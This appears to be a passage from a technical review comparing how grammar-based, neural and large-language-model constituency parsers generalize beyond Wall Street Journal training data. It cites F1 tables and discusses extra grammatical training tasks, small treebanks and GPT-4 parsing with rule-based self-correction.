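One might expect a grammar to transfer well to new kinds of text, since English sentences have subjects and verb phrases whatever they are about. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, tested two older parsers and two neural ones, all trained only on the *Wall Street Journal*. BLLIP is a non-neural parser that Eugene Charniak and colleagues developed. The neural In-Order parser builds the tree step by step and consults the phrases it has already built. The last parser in the table is Kitaev and Klein's, and none of them had pretrained word vectors. The scores are F1:

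| Parser | *Wall Street Journal* | Brown (general prose) | Genia (biomedical) | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley grammar | 90.06 | 84.64 | 79.11 | 77.38 |
| BLLIP | 91.48 | 85.89 | 79.63 | 79.91 |
| In-Order, neural | 91.47 | 85.60 | 80.31 | 79.07 |
| Span parser, neural | 93.27 | 88.04 | 82.68 | 82.22 |

How the Berkeley grammar compares with the span parser depends on how one measures their loss from newspaper to web text. The grammar lost more points (12.7 against 11), but its errors rose by a smaller percentage (128% against 164%) because the span parser made fewer errors to begin with. BLLIP and the In-Order parser allow a fairer comparison, as they started with nearly the same score. BLLIP was slightly better on web text and the In-Order parser on biomedical text, so BLLIP's older design did not generally protect it against unfamiliar text.

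BERT cut the span parser's errors by 35% on newspaper text, 42% on Brown, 28% on biomedical text and 37% on web text. It didn't generally help more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

Fried and colleagues also tested whether a parser with BERT still benefits from using the phrases it has already built. The In-Order parser, which uses them, scored 95.71 F1 on the *Wall Street Journal*, and the span parser scored 95.64, but the In-Order parser got 57.05% of whole trees right, compared with 55.11%. It got more whole trees right on all nine English and Chinese test sets, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, even where its F1 was lower. On the other English texts, its lead in F1 widened for spans of more than 30 or 40 words. Explicit information about the rest of the tree still seems to help, mostly with large structures and whole trees. The two parsers also build trees in different ways, so the lead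 may not come entirely from that information.

The largest reported benefit of grammatical training comes from Cui and colleagues. They applied their two parsers, both trained on newspaper text, to six other kinds of English:

| Text | Ordinary training | With both extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 86.30 | 89.85 |
| Forum posts | 86.29 | 88.52 |
| Law | 92.08 | 95.43 |
| Literature | 86.10 | 90.75 |
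| Product reviews | 83.88 | 88.10 |
| Biomedical | 86.61 | 86.43 |

The share of product-review sentences with a completely correct tree rose by 10.2 points to 33.4%. Cui and colleagues attribute the gains to stable sibling patterns. The frequencies of three-sibling patterns in all these kinds of text correlated with those in the training data at more than 0.75, so a parser that learns the patterns well from newspapers should also do better on other text.

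Even so, the size of the gains is surprising. The extra tasks removed 42% of the errors on legal text but only 5% on newspaper text, and they did nothing for biomedical text. A later comparison also calls for caution because it leaves out the parser with the extra tasks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, tested parsers on the same treebank of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews, and report an average F1 of 88.52 as the best result so far. By Cui and colleagues' figures, the omitted parser averages 90.5 on these five kinds of text. The ordinary parser averaged nearly the same in both papers (86.9 and 87.1), so the test conditions must have been similar. Someone should rerun the parser with the extra tasks, because it is the strongest evidence that explicit grammatical training helps.

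Guo and colleagues used information about the surrounding tree differently. Before ordinary training, they adjusted the encoder so that a constituent's vector became more similar to those of its parent, sibling and children, and less similar to those of invalid spans with nearly the same boundaries. They used 10,000 trees from the five new kinds of text, in which GPT-4 had replaced most of the words. Training on these trees without the adjustment gave an average F1 of 87.81, and the adjustment raised it to 88.52. This gain is much smaller than the 3.6 points from the two extra tasks, and part of it may come from practice at telling real constituents from invalid spans rather than from information about parents or siblings.

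### Small treebanks

Cui and colleagues' method was no more useful for small treebanks than for larger ones, although a grammar should be most valuable when there are few trees to learn from. On Hungarian, Basque and Polish, which have about 6,600 to 8,100 training sentences each, its average F1 was 94.34. The ordinary parser averaged 94.12 when they trained it themselves and 94.30 in its published results. For French, German and Korean, which have roughly 15,000 to 40,000 training sentences, the average rose from 88.85 to 89.00. The method probably didn't help small treebanks more because patterns counted from a few thousand sentences are unreliable. A grammar written by a linguist would avoid this problem, since its rules would not come from the treebank.

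Pretraining also supplies knowledge from outside the treebank. Dakota and Kübler's parser reached an F1 of 92.68 with 5,000 English training sentences, while the Berkeley grammar reached 90.06 with eight times as many. The two were tested on different sentences, and BERT must account for part of the lead. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would train grammars and neural parsers, with and without pretraining, on samples of perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences.

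### The most accurate parsers

Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026), in *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, list the best F1 scores to date on the Penn Treebank. The five highest, from 96.33 to 96.40, come from 2019 and 2020 systems that use XLNet as their encoder. None of these systems searches with a list of production rules, but some add other explicit information.

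The system that scored 96.40, from *Improving Constituency Parsing with Span Attention*, uses predicted word categories and a kind of lexicon, which lists sequences of up to five words without categories or spelling features. For each span, the parser finds the listed sequences inside it and adds a weighted average of their vectors to the span vector. On development data, this raised F1 from 95.78 to 95.93 for English with XLNet, and from 93.65 to 93.83 for Chinese with BERT. These small gains may be slightly overstated, because the list included sequences from the development data.

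Two of the other systems also learn from dependency trees, which identify the main word of each phrase as head rules once did. In one, by Junru Zhou and Hai Zhao, the trees raised the BERT version's test F1 from 95.72 to 95.84.

Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid's parser uses no grammar, chart or other parsing algorithm. They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained transformer that reads one text and writes another, to copy the sentence and insert marks where phrases begin and end. Nothing in the model forces the marks to form a tree, yet the parser's F1 was 96.24. Its accuracy fell on long phrases and long sentences, where an early mistake can lead to others.

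At the other extreme, *DPH Parser* (Ghaly, 2026) describes a parser built from a small set of hand-written rules and a program that assigns word categories. The parser linked 52.6% of words to the right head on English test data, far below the 93.4% that the neural parser UDPipe 2.0 reached on a standard English treebank. A larger set of rules might do better.

### Language models as parsers

A language model that has not been trained on a treebank is a useful contrast, because it may know English well without knowing how the treebank draws its trees. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, gave several such models five example trees and asked them to parse new sentences. They then tested whether rules from the treebank would help. After correcting outputs that had changed the sentence's words, a program looked for rules in the model's tree that never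 occur in the treebank. It gave the model up to five similar rules that do occur, with examples, and asked it to revise the tree. These are the F1 scores for GPT-4, with Kitaev and Klein's trained parser for comparison:

| Parser | English news | Chinese | Five other kinds of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five examples | 73.38 | 44.69 | 65.01 |
| GPT-4, with corrections | 83.50 | 64.99 | 74.32 |
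| Trained span parser | 95.82 | 90.74 | 87.43 |

Here explicit rules made a large difference. With randomly chosen examples, F1 on English news was only 75.16, so most of the improvement did not come from simply adding examples. GPT-4's accuracy on rules that don't occur in the treebank also rose from 35.3% to 48.0%, so it had learned more than which rules to copy. Part of the overall gain came from correcting words that the model had added, dropped or changed, which has little to do with grammar.

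Such mistakes in form can account for much of a low score. GPT-4 averaged 29.33 on five kinds of text when Guo and colleagues counted every sentence, and 78.72 when they counted only valid trees. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) restricted a model's output with a formal grammar. LLaMA-33B's share of valid trees rose from 64.2% to 100%, and its F1 rose from 42.9 to 54.6. The remaining errors were about which phrases the sentence contains, and guaranteeing valid form cannot correct those.

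*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) concludes from similar failures that a grammar should propose the trees and a language model should only choose between them. In the paper's preliminary tests, GPT-4o linked 12.4% of words to the right head without examples. In a test with 20 ambiguous prepositional phrases, GPT-4 judged parses correctly 95% of the time when told which phrase to examine, but 50% without that hint.

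Training on a treebank removes most of this difficulty without any grammar. After Matsuda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, it linked 95.2% of words to the right head, a higher score than UDPipe 2.0's on the same treebank. The 12.4% figure therefore reflects a lack of training on the task more than an inability to produce trees. In constituency parsing, Bai, Wu and colleagues found in *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) that fine-tuned language models still scored below span parsers, partly because some of their trees were invalid or changed the sentence. All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't reliably indicate how well the models of late 2026 can parse.
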